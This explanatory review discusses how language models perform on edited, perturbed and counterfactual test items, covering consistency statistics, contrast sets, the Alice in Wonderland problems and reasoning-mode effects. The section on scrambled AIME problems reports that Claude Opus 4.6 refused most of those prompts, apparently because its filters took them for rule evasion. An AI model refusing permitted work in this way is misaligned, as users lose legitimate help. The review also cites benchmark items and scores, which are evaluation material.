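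If a model's answers merely vary at random with the wording, paraphrases should lower its consistency but not its average accuracy. If paraphrases also lower average accuracy, there is probably another cause. The model may have memorised the original wording, the paraphrases may be clumsy, or the researchers may have chosen original questions that models were known to solve.

### Does the model lack some other skill?

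An edit can require a skill that has little to do with the one under test. Suppose a model has to add in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The sum 15 + 26 is then 42 instead of 41. A model that answers 41 may be repeating ordinary arithmetic from memory, or it may not know how base 9 works. A simpler question, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20), can separate the two explanations.

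Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, included comprehension checks of this kind when they changed the rules of familiar tasks. They created 11 such tasks and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, with or without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, but in most cases they still did better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the rules does not fully explain its lower scores. Wu's team concluded that the models' abstract grasp of these tasks was limited.

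However, a comprehension check shows only that a model understands the rule. The model may still apply it badly because it has had little practice. Finding the number after 18 in base 9 takes one step, while addition takes several, and each can go wrong. People who understand base 9 also make more mistakes in it than in ordinary arithmetic.

A dispute about letter-string puzzles depends on whether a drop shows a shortcut or something else. For example, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these puzzles.

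Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and GPT models analogy puzzles that used altered alphabets. They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and listed the new order in the prompt. If *u* and *b* have traded places, for example, *a u c d* becomes *a u c e*. On the simplest puzzles, averaged across alphabets including the ordinary one, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. The models usually passed a comprehension check that asked for the letter before or after a given one.

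The difference was smaller on harder puzzles, where the solver also had to apply the same change to a different kind of string, such as numbers or doubled letters. On these, people scored only 35.8% and GPT-4 scored 27.1%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, they argue that puzzles with the altered alphabet test counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models are known to count badly, so the team let GPT-4 write and run code. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles in which letters moved one place along the alphabet and 30 of 60 in which they moved two. These results did not differ significantly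 from people's (*p* = 0.50), whereas GPT-4 without code did clearly worse than people.

The errors also fit this explanation. GPT-4 with code failed nine of the ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by a two-place step, and it used code to measure the step only in the one it solved. Another 23 of its 50 errors (46%) followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting them all. In Lewis and Mitchell's earlier study, 39% of people's errors were of this kind.

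But GPT-4 with code also usually wrote out its reasoning, while GPT-4 without code had to give only the answer. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning, and testing GPT-4 with reasoning but no code would show how much. The comparison with people is also imprecise. GPT-4 with code solved 58% of the puzzles, but with only 120 puzzles, the margin of error is about 9 points either way.

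Counting less obviously explains another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They tested GPT-4 and people on grids of digits with one missing cell, to be filled by finding the pattern. When the gap was always in the last cell, GPT-4 scored 81.0% and people 71.5%. When it could be in any cell, GPT-4 scored 47.7% and people 77.1%. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions, so it passed a comprehension check. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score, so unfamiliar symbols did not cause the drop. The cause may have been a different side skill, working backwards. A model that writes from left to right can fill a final gap by continuing the pattern, but it may have to work backwards to fill an earlier one, and the prompt did not allow it to write out those steps.

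The dispute is partly about whether the test is meant to measure GPT-4's ability to find an abstract rule at all or to predict how models will perform on unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-4's success with code is good evidence that it can find such a rule. The results with altered alphabets show that, whatever the reason, these models' scores on ordinary puzzles do not predict their performance on unfamiliar ones.

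### How consistent should a model of this accuracy be?

Johnson and Marasović separate consistency from accuracy by comparing each model with an imaginary one that gives the same number of right answers, scattered at random over the pairs. Relative consistency is the probability that the imaginary model gets both answers right in no more pairs than the real model does.

Suppose there are *n* pairs, and a model answers *a* of the 2*n* items correctly. The number of ways to get exactly *c* pairs fully right is

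C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*),

where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* things from *n*. The first factor chooses the pairs that are fully right. The second chooses the pairs that are half right, and the third counts which half is right in each of them. Dividing by C(2*n*, *a*), the number of ways to place all the right answers, gives the probability of *c*. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities from the lowest possible *c* up to the observed one.

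With five pairs and six right answers, there are 210 possible arrangements.

| Pairs fully right | Arrangements | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 38% |
| 2 | 120 | 95% |
| 3 | 10 | 100% |

Suppose a model answers five pairs of items and makes four errors. If the errors fall in four different pairs, leaving one pair fully right, the pattern is typical of a shortcut. If the model instead misses both items in two pairs and gets the other three pairs fully right, the pattern suggests that some pairs are difficult in both versions.

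Relative consistency can reverse the ranking of two models. In an example from Johnson and Marasović with 100 pairs, one model has an accuracy of 65% and gets 45 pairs fully right. Another has an accuracy of 75% and gets 55 fully right. The second is better on both counts, but its relative consistency is 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first. If errors were scattered at random, the first would average about 42 fully correct pairs and the second about 56, so the first does better than expected and the second slightly worse.

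The 2020 results show a similar reversal, though across two different tasks. The sentence parser's consistency was 17.3%, about twice the 8.0% of the model tested on MC-TACO. But the parser's relative consistency was close to zero, while the other model's was 95.2%. If errors were random, the parser's accuracy would give a consistency of about 31%, and the MC-TACO model's about 7%. The parser therefore got only one item of a pair right unusually often, which suggests a shortcut more strongly than its consistency alone does.

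A high relative consistency is less informative. Both versions of a hard item tend to be hard, but Johnson and Marasović assume that all items are equally difficult. Errors therefore concentrate in the same pairs, which raises relative consistency even if the model handles edits no better than others. The measure also pools original and edited items, so it doesn't reflect the accuracy gap between them. The MC-TACO model had a relative consistency of 95.2% but one of the largest accuracy gaps of 2020.

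Small differences in consistency need careful interpretation. In one comparison on CondaQA's affirmative edits, adding a second training objective raised consistency from 43.4% to 44.4% but lowered relative consistency from 26.6% to 19.4%. The added training made the model more accurate, but its consistency rose less than expected from the extra correct answers.

### Are the edited items sound?

Some datasets called "contrast sets" contain no edits that change the answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets*, Sanwal (2024) used a program to replace verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms and kept the original labels. The only model tested was ELECTRA-small, a small BERT-era model trained on SNLI, which is not a large language model in the current sense. It scored 89.9% on the original pairs and 72.5% on the edited ones.

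The edits were meant to preserve meaning, so this drop can at most show that models are oversensitive to such edits. Yet Sanwal concludes that models change their answers too little when the meaning changes.

Two of the three errors that Sanwal discusses may not be errors. In one, a woman is painting stars on a picture of the American flag, and the hypothesis changes from "The woman is sewing" to "The woman is a tailor". The recorded answer is still "contradiction", but the model's answer, "neutral", is better, since a tailor can paint. In the other, the premise describes a man talking on his phone, and "talks" becomes "babbles" in the hypothesis. The model no longer predicts that the hypothesis follows from the premise, and most readers would probably agree. Sanwal checked the new sentences for grammar and coherence, but that doesn't guarantee that the old label still fits.

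*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) also uses "contrast set" for copies that keep the original label. Language models wrote these copies, including OpenAI's GPT models and smaller Llama models. Results from such sets belong with paraphrase tests and are not comparable with the scores of Gardner's team.

Language models can also write answer-changing edits. For *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro revise SNLI hypotheses to fit new labels, which produced 3,000 items in 90 minutes, and checked 10% of them by hand. ELECTRA-small scored 89.0% on the originals and 83.2% on the edited pairs, a drop of 5.8 points. BERT had lost 16.1 points on the hypotheses that Kaushik's crowdworkers revised. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that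 Gemini's edits were easier. One reason may be that the prompt for contradictions told Gemini to make them obvious. In the study by Gill and colleagues, machine-written edits of DROP were also easier than human-written ones.

Adding the 3,000 edited pairs to the training data raised ELECTRA-small's score on those pairs from 83.2% to 90.6%. Its score on a second set from Gemini, with new kinds of edit, rose from 85.0% to 87.9%. The second result is better evidence of a general improvement because the first came from testing the model on items it had trained on. However, both sets may share patterns from the model that generated them.

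Using a model only to check test items can also make the test easier. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more acceptable than the other. A model passes if it gives the more acceptable sentence the higher probability. The pairs came from an English and a Quebec French benchmark with at least 12 human judgements per pair, so Tang and Qu could tell which labels most people supported.

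In the main test, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each sentence separately, and the filter rejected a pair if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating. Removing the rejected pairs raised the average accuracy of ten small open models by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference.

The higher score is a problem because most of the rejected pairs did not have wrong labels. The filter removed 426 of the 1,693 French pairs, and a majority of the judges supported the labels of 341 of these. It also kept 27 of the 112 French pairs whose labels lacked majority support. Among the pairs in both languages whose labels had majority support, the ten models scored 18.9 points lower on those the filter rejected than on those it kept. The models also scored lower on the pairs that one human judge rejected, but the gap was smaller, at 13.7 points. The machine filter evidently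 removed many fair questions that language models find difficult.

Filtering hardly changed the ranking of the ten models, so it is less of a problem for studies that only rank models. But a study of the accuracy gap depends on absolute scores, and a filter applied only to the edited items will make the gap look too small. This may have happened in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, where the drop almost disappeared after GPT-5.5 had filtered the questions. Tang and Qu's evidence is about grammar and models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be quite different for maths problems and stronger models.

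### Could the drop be chance?

If a model scores *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% margin of error is about twice that. On the 64 puzzles that Malek and colleagues also re-set, the margin is about 12 points either way for a score of 50% and about 10 for a score of 80%. On the 279 problems of *MATH-Perturb*, the margins are 6 and 5 points. Removing randomness from a model's output doesn't reduce these margins, because they come from the choice of items.

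The margin of error for a difference between two scores is larger when the scores come from separate samples. For example, o3 scored about 5 points higher on the re-set puzzles than on the edited ones, and the margin would be 14 points if the two versions were separate samples.

A difficult original often has a difficult edited copy, so a model's results on the two are not independent. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the pairs in which the results differ. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model gets only the original right, and *c* the number in which it gets only the edited item right. With *n* pairs in total, the accuracy gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. If the edits make no difference on average, each of the *b* + *c* pairs is equally likely to be of either kind. The test calculates how often chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

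GPT-4o's results on *MATH-Perturb* show why these counts matter. It solved 187 of the originals and 173 of the simple edits, a gap of 5 points. With separate samples, the margin would be about 8 points, and the gap could easily be chance. In a paired test, the same two scores can lead to opposite conclusions:

- If GPT-4o lost 14 problems and gained none, the gap is almost certainly real. Chance would produce such a one-sided split about once in 8,000 tries.
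- If it lost 44 and gained 30, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 13% of the time.

Readers can't tell from the two accuracy scores alone which case applies. If a study also reports consistency on the same pairs, they can calculate *b* and *c* and run the test themselves.

On a set of 64 pairs, a difference must be at least six items, or 9.4 points, to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, and six is enough only if no items change the other way. o3's gain of three re-set puzzles is too small to reach the threshold, whatever the mix of individual changes. Chance is less likely to explain why all nine models gained, but they answered the same puzzles, so their results don't count as nine independent experiments.

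For the same reason, several edits of one original are not independent items. The problems in *GSM-Symbolic*, for instance, come from only 100 templates. A bootstrap can estimate how a model would do on new templates by drawing whole templates at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap many times. Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap for changed answers on MedQA, drawing whole questions so that each question's gender swap and paraphrase stayed together.

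Running many tests also produces false alarms. When there is no real effect, a 5% threshold gives one in every 20 tests on average. In their main experiment on patient descriptions, Yang's team therefore divided the threshold by 12 within each group of 12 tests, and only 5 of 120 results passed. They did not apply this correction to MedQA, where they tested two models on two measures. Dividing by four would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125. The larger model's reaction to gender had *p*-values of 0.038 and 0.016, so it would not have passed on either measure.

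## Do larger models and longer reasoning close the gap?

Newer and larger models usually do better than older ones on the same edited items, but longer reasoning helps with some edits and hurts with others. In a 2025 test, switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode cut its accuracy on altered puzzles from 68% to 37%. In a 2026 test, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort solved competition problems almost as well from scrambled text as from ordinary text. Longer reasoning seems to hurt most when an edited item resembles a famous problem whose solution no longer applies.

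### Three positions and what they predict

The results on edited items allow three readings:

- *The gap closes.* Models miss edits because they aren't yet good enough. On a fixed set of edited items, stronger models should have smaller gaps, and fresh edits of the same kind should not bring the gap back.
- *The gap moves.* Models learn to handle the edits of a few years ago but still rely on familiar patterns elsewhere. Old sets should become easy, while harder edits that a careful person can follow should open a new gap in the newest models.
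- *The gap only seems to move.* Authors discard the edits that current models handle and publish the ones they fail. Gaps should be large where authors chose items by looking at models' answers, and small where they didn't.

Bowman's warning about items chosen because a model fails them applies here, but testing a second model can help reveal such selection. Suppose an author writes 1,000 edits and publishes only the 100 that one model fails. An equally good model whose errors are unrelated would score about 90% on those 100. If models not used in the selection also do badly, the edits have exposed a weakness that models share. The published set still wouldn't show how common that weakness is, because it leaves out the other 900 edits.

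Older results don't establish whether larger models and longer reasoning close the gap. Flan-T5 was far more consistent than its predecessors on some of the 2020 contrast sets, but not on BoolQ or DROP. On the hard edits in *MATH-Perturb*, o1-mini lost fewer points than GPT-4o, but its error rate grew by a larger factor. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were equally good at predicting the output of unedited programs, but their scores differed by almost 20 points on changed inputs. Malek's team also told its puzzle editors to try another edit if models no longer gave the old answer, which suggests that the puzzles were selected for edits on which models failed.

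### One family, four sets of numbers

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) asked language models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

The team used four variants, in which Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, 4 and 2, 1 and 4, or 4 and 1. The correct answers are 7, 3, 5 and 2. The variants differ only in the numbers and in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, so the same method solves all four. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and nearly always wrong when she had 1 brother and 4 sisters. The team ran each variant 60 times, so chance can't explain such a large difference.

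On the variants that models found hard, the most common wrong answer was *M*, the number of sisters given in the text, which leaves Alice out. Yet the models did well on a control question, "How many girls are there in total?", which has the same answer and also requires counting Alice. They could evidently count her as one of the girls in the family, but often failed to count her as her brother's sister.

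None of the four variants is an original item, so there is no accuracy gap to calculate. The measure here is instead the difference in accuracy between the best and worst variants, which an average would hide. The evidence is also narrow, because four versions of one template are closer to one test item than to four. Nezhurina's team acknowledges that its problems lack variety.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues later tested whether a high score on the published problem carries over to a new one (*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, 2026). They report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, solved all four variants almost every time and also succeeded when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished version in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has 3 sisters, Bob has 6 brothers, and the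 question is how many brothers Alice has (7, counting Bob).

The team suspects that the published problem had entered Claude's training data. To show that this could produce the pattern, it trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the problem. Llama's scores rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the published variants, but stayed low on the version with both siblings. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened to Claude, and a month is a short time for a new problem to reach a model's training data. The two versions also differ a little in the steps they require. Even so, showing that the gap has closed requires testing models on new edits as well as old ones.

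### Harder relatives

A longer version, AIW+, asks how many cousins Alice has. In one variant, Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's childless sister has 6 nephews and nieces, and her father's brother has 5 nephews and nieces and 2 sons. Both counts of nephews and nieces include Alice and her two siblings, so she has 6 − 3 = 3 cousins on her mother's side and 5 − 3 + 2 = 4 on her father's, for a total of 7.

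OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly every run of all six AIW+ variants. The smaller o1-mini scored close to zero, although it is also a reasoning model, so reasoning training alone was not enough. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus stayed below 20%. The larger reasoning model's advantage is consistent with the view that the gap closes as models improve. However, AIW+ is much harder than the original problem, so o1-mini may have failed for reasons other than relying on a shortcut.

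After o1-preview solved AIW+, Nezhurina and colleagues designed another problem to try to make the strongest model fail. It describes two groups of colleagues who share one member, Matilda, and asks how many female colleagues she has. o1-preview scored a little under 80% overall, with less than 60% on one variant and more than 80% on another. o1-mini's scores varied more but did not collapse as they had on AIW+.

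The gap seems to have moved to a harder problem, but the researchers were looking for a problem on which o1-preview would struggle. The swing may also be partly due to chance. With 30 runs per variant, the minimum in this study, the best and worst of six equally difficult variants would typically differ by about 20 points. GPT-4's swing from nearly 0% to nearly 100% on the original problem is much stronger evidence of a gap.

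### High benchmark scores and low puzzle scores

For newer reasoning models, the team used a version about friends, because the original might have leaked into their training data. Alice has some male friends and *M* female friends, and everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The model must say how many female friends a male friend of Alice has, which is again *M* + 1.

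Several of the models are distilled, meaning their developers trained them on reasoning written by a stronger model. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes the project that produced one of them, OpenThoughts3-7B. The table compares percentage accuracy on the friends problem with that on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, and MATH-500, a selection of problems from MATH.

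| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled Llama 8B | 41.7 | 89.1 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 10.7 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 |

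Success on competition problems evidently does not guarantee success on the much easier friends problem. OpenThoughts3-7B matched o1-mini on MATH-500 and beat it on AIME, but solved the friends problem only 7% of the time, compared with 53% for o1-mini. The model with the lowest MATH-500 score, s1.1-32B, did best on the friends problem.

Size explains only part of the pattern. Among the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did far better than the 8-billion one, but the larger Qwen did worse than the smaller one. The larger Qwen scored 0.3%, almost 70 points less than s1.1-32B, which has the same number of parameters. That is well below the roughly 10% that Nezhurina's team estimates a model could get by guessing a small number, so it probably made the same mistake almost every time, such as not counting Alice.

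On average across the friends problem and the two harder ones, the largest ordinary chat models scored below 20%, most 32-billion-parameter reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%, and o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by giving DeepSeek-V3 further training in reasoning, did much better than V3. These results support the view that the gap closes, at least for average accuracy. But the scores of most reasoning models still swung widely between variants. Nezhurina and colleagues found only weak swings in o1-preview and o3-mini, and they couldn't rule out that these two models had seen similar problems in training. The newest model in the study's main results, OpenThoughts3-7B, dates from mid-2025.

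### The same model with reasoning off and on

DeepSeek-R1 loses its advantage over V3 when the edited items resemble well-known problems. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on such items. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the pair as only temporarily infertile, which turned the puzzle back into the famous one whose answer follows the Fibonacci sequence. Another problem stated that *z* was a positive real number, but the model treated it as a complex number, as in the familiar version.

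The set contains 84 maths problems and 80 puzzles. To make the maths problems, a language model proposed five new conditions for each of 90 AIME and 130 MATH-500 problems. A second model and then a human annotator kept only the proposals that made sense, had a solution and changed the answer. This left 34 of the 450 AIME proposals and 50 of the 650 MATH-500 proposals. The puzzles are simplified versions of ten classic puzzles.

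The comparison covers seven groups of related models. In four of them, the same model ran with its reasoning mode off and on, which is the cleanest design because nothing else about the model changes. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the test compares short reasoning with long reasoning. Each model answered every question 16 times.

Jang's team wanted to separate models that overlook a condition from models that notice it and then abandon it. Another language model therefore read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether it had taken in the conditions. The main score is accuracy among the responses that passed this check. If *p*ₖ is 1 when response *k* passes and 0 when it doesn't, and *c*ₖ is 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it isn't, the score is

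Σ *c*ₖ*p*ₖ / Σ *p*ₖ.

The table gives this score in per cent, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

| Model | Edited AIME | Edited MATH-500 | Edited puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1 → 33.3 | 50.5 → 34.6 | 74.3 → 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2 → 24.1 | 55.5 → 27.5 | 74.2 → 38.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 → 50.5 | 56.6 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 40.4 | 80.0 → 65.9 |

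Reasoning lowered the score in all 12 cases, but many of the differences are too small to mean much because each score has a reported uncertainty of 3 to 8 points. The losses are clear for the two Qwen models and for Claude on the puzzles. Gemini's scores barely changed on two of the three sets. Despite being larger, Qwen3-235B scored lower than Qwen3-32B on both maths sets when reasoning was on.

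DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on all three sets, with the largest difference on the puzzles (51.7% against 66.2%). R1 did better than V3 on the friends problem, probably because that problem had no famous solution to repeat, so longer reasoning helped R1 work out the answer. When a classic problem has been altered, longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to return to the original solution.

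A few comparisons favor reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini did better than ChatGPT-4o on the edited MATH-500 problems, although these two aren't modes of the same model. On the puzzles, QwQ-32B beat its non-reasoning counterpart by 38.4% to 30.2% if responses that missed a condition are included.

The main score also doesn't measure how often models replaced a condition, because a response can account for a condition and still fail through faulty arithmetic. For a more direct measure, Jang and colleagues used a text-similarity program to compare each paragraph of a response with written solutions to the original and edited problems. In wrong answers by reasoning models, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the response went on. Ordinary models showed no consistent pattern. The measure is crude, since the two solutions may share much of their vocabulary, but the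 trend agrees with the team's explanation.

An experiment with Qwen3-32B shows the trade-off most clearly. With reasoning on and no special limit, the model solved 72.8% of the original AIME problems and 29.6% of the edited ones, a gap of 43 points. When it had to answer after at most 2,000 tokens (words and word pieces), the gap reversed, and it solved 28.7% of the originals and 51.5% of the edited problems. The edited problems were evidently easier when the model reasoned only briefly, so greater difficulty can't explain the 43-point gap, though it might explain the gap in *MATH-Perturb*.

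In some responses, models treated an unusual condition as a typing error or a bad translation. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no such errors and that it had to follow the instructions, its accuracy on the edited AIME problems rose to between 36.0% and 42.6%, depending on the wording. Mistaking unusual conditions for errors may therefore explain part of the gap, as it did for the Chinese brain-teasers in RoR-Bench, but most of the gap remained.

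These results support the view that the gap moves, because training that helps with difficult originals can make altered versions harder. Selection is a weak explanation for the maths results, since the filter checked whether an edit was valid, not whether models failed it. It is a stronger explanation for the puzzle results, because the puzzles are partly based on an earlier collection of easy questions that language models get wrong. The newest models tested were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3, all from the first half of 2025. Jang's team reports scores on the original problems only for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, so nobody can calculate how much reasoning widened the gap for the other models.

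### Scrambled text with the same answer

Frontier models from 2026 coped well with much more drastic edits that left the right answer unchanged. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways. One reverses the order of the words, another puts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, and others write the text in a zigzag across a grid or mix two problems together letter by letter. A program can reverse every rewrite exactly, and the prompt explained the rule where a rewrite needed decoding.

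The average drop in accuracy was 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's accuracy fell because it refused most of the prompts that required it to rearrange symbols, not because it reasoned badly, so the 52% should not count as evidence that it is poor at following altered text. Golikov's team suspects, but did not test, that Claude's safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

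Two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Qwen3-30B solved 16% of the 2024 problems when alternate lines ran backwards and almost none when the text ran up and down in columns. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% with the alternating lines and 65% with the columns. Some of these failures may have happened because the models ran out of tokens. They had to decode the text and solve the problem within 32,000 tokens, and the researchers counted unfinished responses as wrong.

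The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini support the view that the gap closes. Golikov's team chose rewrites that disrupt how models split text into tokens, but applied them to every problem instead of keeping only the ones models failed. But the test can't show whether these models would notice a changed condition, because a model that decodes a problem, recognises it and recalls the published answer is still right. The team also ran GPT-5.4 and Claude only at their highest reasoning settings, so there is no comparison with shorter reasoning.

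Another experiment by Golikov and colleagues suggests that a model's earlier reasoning can interfere with its later reasoning. They asked models to solve several unrelated, unedited problems in one response and scored only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell for every open model tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, while the commercial models were less affected. This could help explain why long reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy, although reasoning at length about one problem is not the same as solving several in a row.

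### Typing errors and GPT-5.4's thinking mode

Ordinary typing errors hurt GPT-5.4's performance more than scrambled competition problems did. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words in each test item by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. They tested GPT-5.4 in standard mode (reasoning off) and thinking mode (high reasoning effort).

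The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the keyboard errors, with 100 items per task. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Task | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 → 77 | 89 → 70 |
| PIQA | 95 → 79 | 91 → 83 |
| HellaSwag | 83 → 77 | 86 → 63 |
| GSM8K | 97 → 93 | 96 → 87 |
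| Average | 90.8 → 81.5 | 90.5 → 75.8 |

The thinking mode lost 14.7 points on average, and the standard mode lost 9.3. Swapped letters had a smaller effect, but the thinking mode again lost more, 8.7 points compared with 5.0. On PIQA, however, the thinking mode lost less than the standard mode in both tests.

Each task has only 100 items, so the individual rows are unreliable, but the overall difference is probably real. The standard mode got 326 of the 400 mistyped items right and the thinking mode got 303. If both modes received the same text, this difference of 23 items is significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test unless there were more than 137 items that only one mode got right. That would require the two modes' errors to overlap less than expected by chance, but difficult items normally cause errors in both.

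Zhu's team suggests that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps, but this is a guess because the team had no access to GPT-5.4's internal workings. Its experiments on open models support a more general explanation, which is that a typing error breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, so the model fails to recognize the word and attends less to the relevant text. Adding fillers such as "um" made prompts longer without this effect and hardly changed accuracy.

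Some of the edits may not preserve the answer. If a swap turns 16 into 61, nobody can recover the original number from the text, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. After characters were swapped in GSM8K problems that four open models had solved, the models failed 77% of the problems in which a number had changed and 33% of the others. A model gets credit for having memorised the old answer but not for calculating correctly with the new number. This flaw affects GSM8K most and is unlikely to explain the thinking mode's large drop on HellaSwag.

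In the same study, keyboard errors lowered the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B by 18 points and that of Llama-3.3-70B by about 1. Swapped letters lowered the scores by 28 and 13 points respectively. This is some evidence that the gap closes with scale, although the two models come from different releases. Progress between generations is less clear, because GPT-4o lost 8.0 points to keyboard errors, a little less than the newer GPT-5.4 lost in standard mode and much less than it lost in thinking mode.

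### The comparison that is missing

To test the three positions directly, researchers would write the edits before running any model and keep every valid one, whatever the models' answers. They would then give the originals and edited copies to several generations of models, with reasoning off and on. If the gap is closing, it should shrink from one generation to the next on all kinds of edit. If it is moving, it should shrink on simple edits but persist on edits that make a well-known solution fail. If authors' choices create it, it should be small throughout, even for models that do badly on published sets.

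Such a test would need more items than most existing sets contain. Suppose one model has a gap of 10 points and its successor a gap of 5, and each model gets exactly one of the two items right in about 15% of pairs. If their errors are unrelated, a study would need roughly 900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* has 84 edited maths problems, and *MATH-Perturb* has 279 original problems.

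The models should also include recent ones, since newer models don't always do better. Gemma 3-27B, for example, led on questions with an added "not". Researchers could avoid contamination by writing new edits today and running old and new models on them before publishing, when none of the models could have seen the edits in training. This is possible because many open models from 2023 onwards can still be downloaded.
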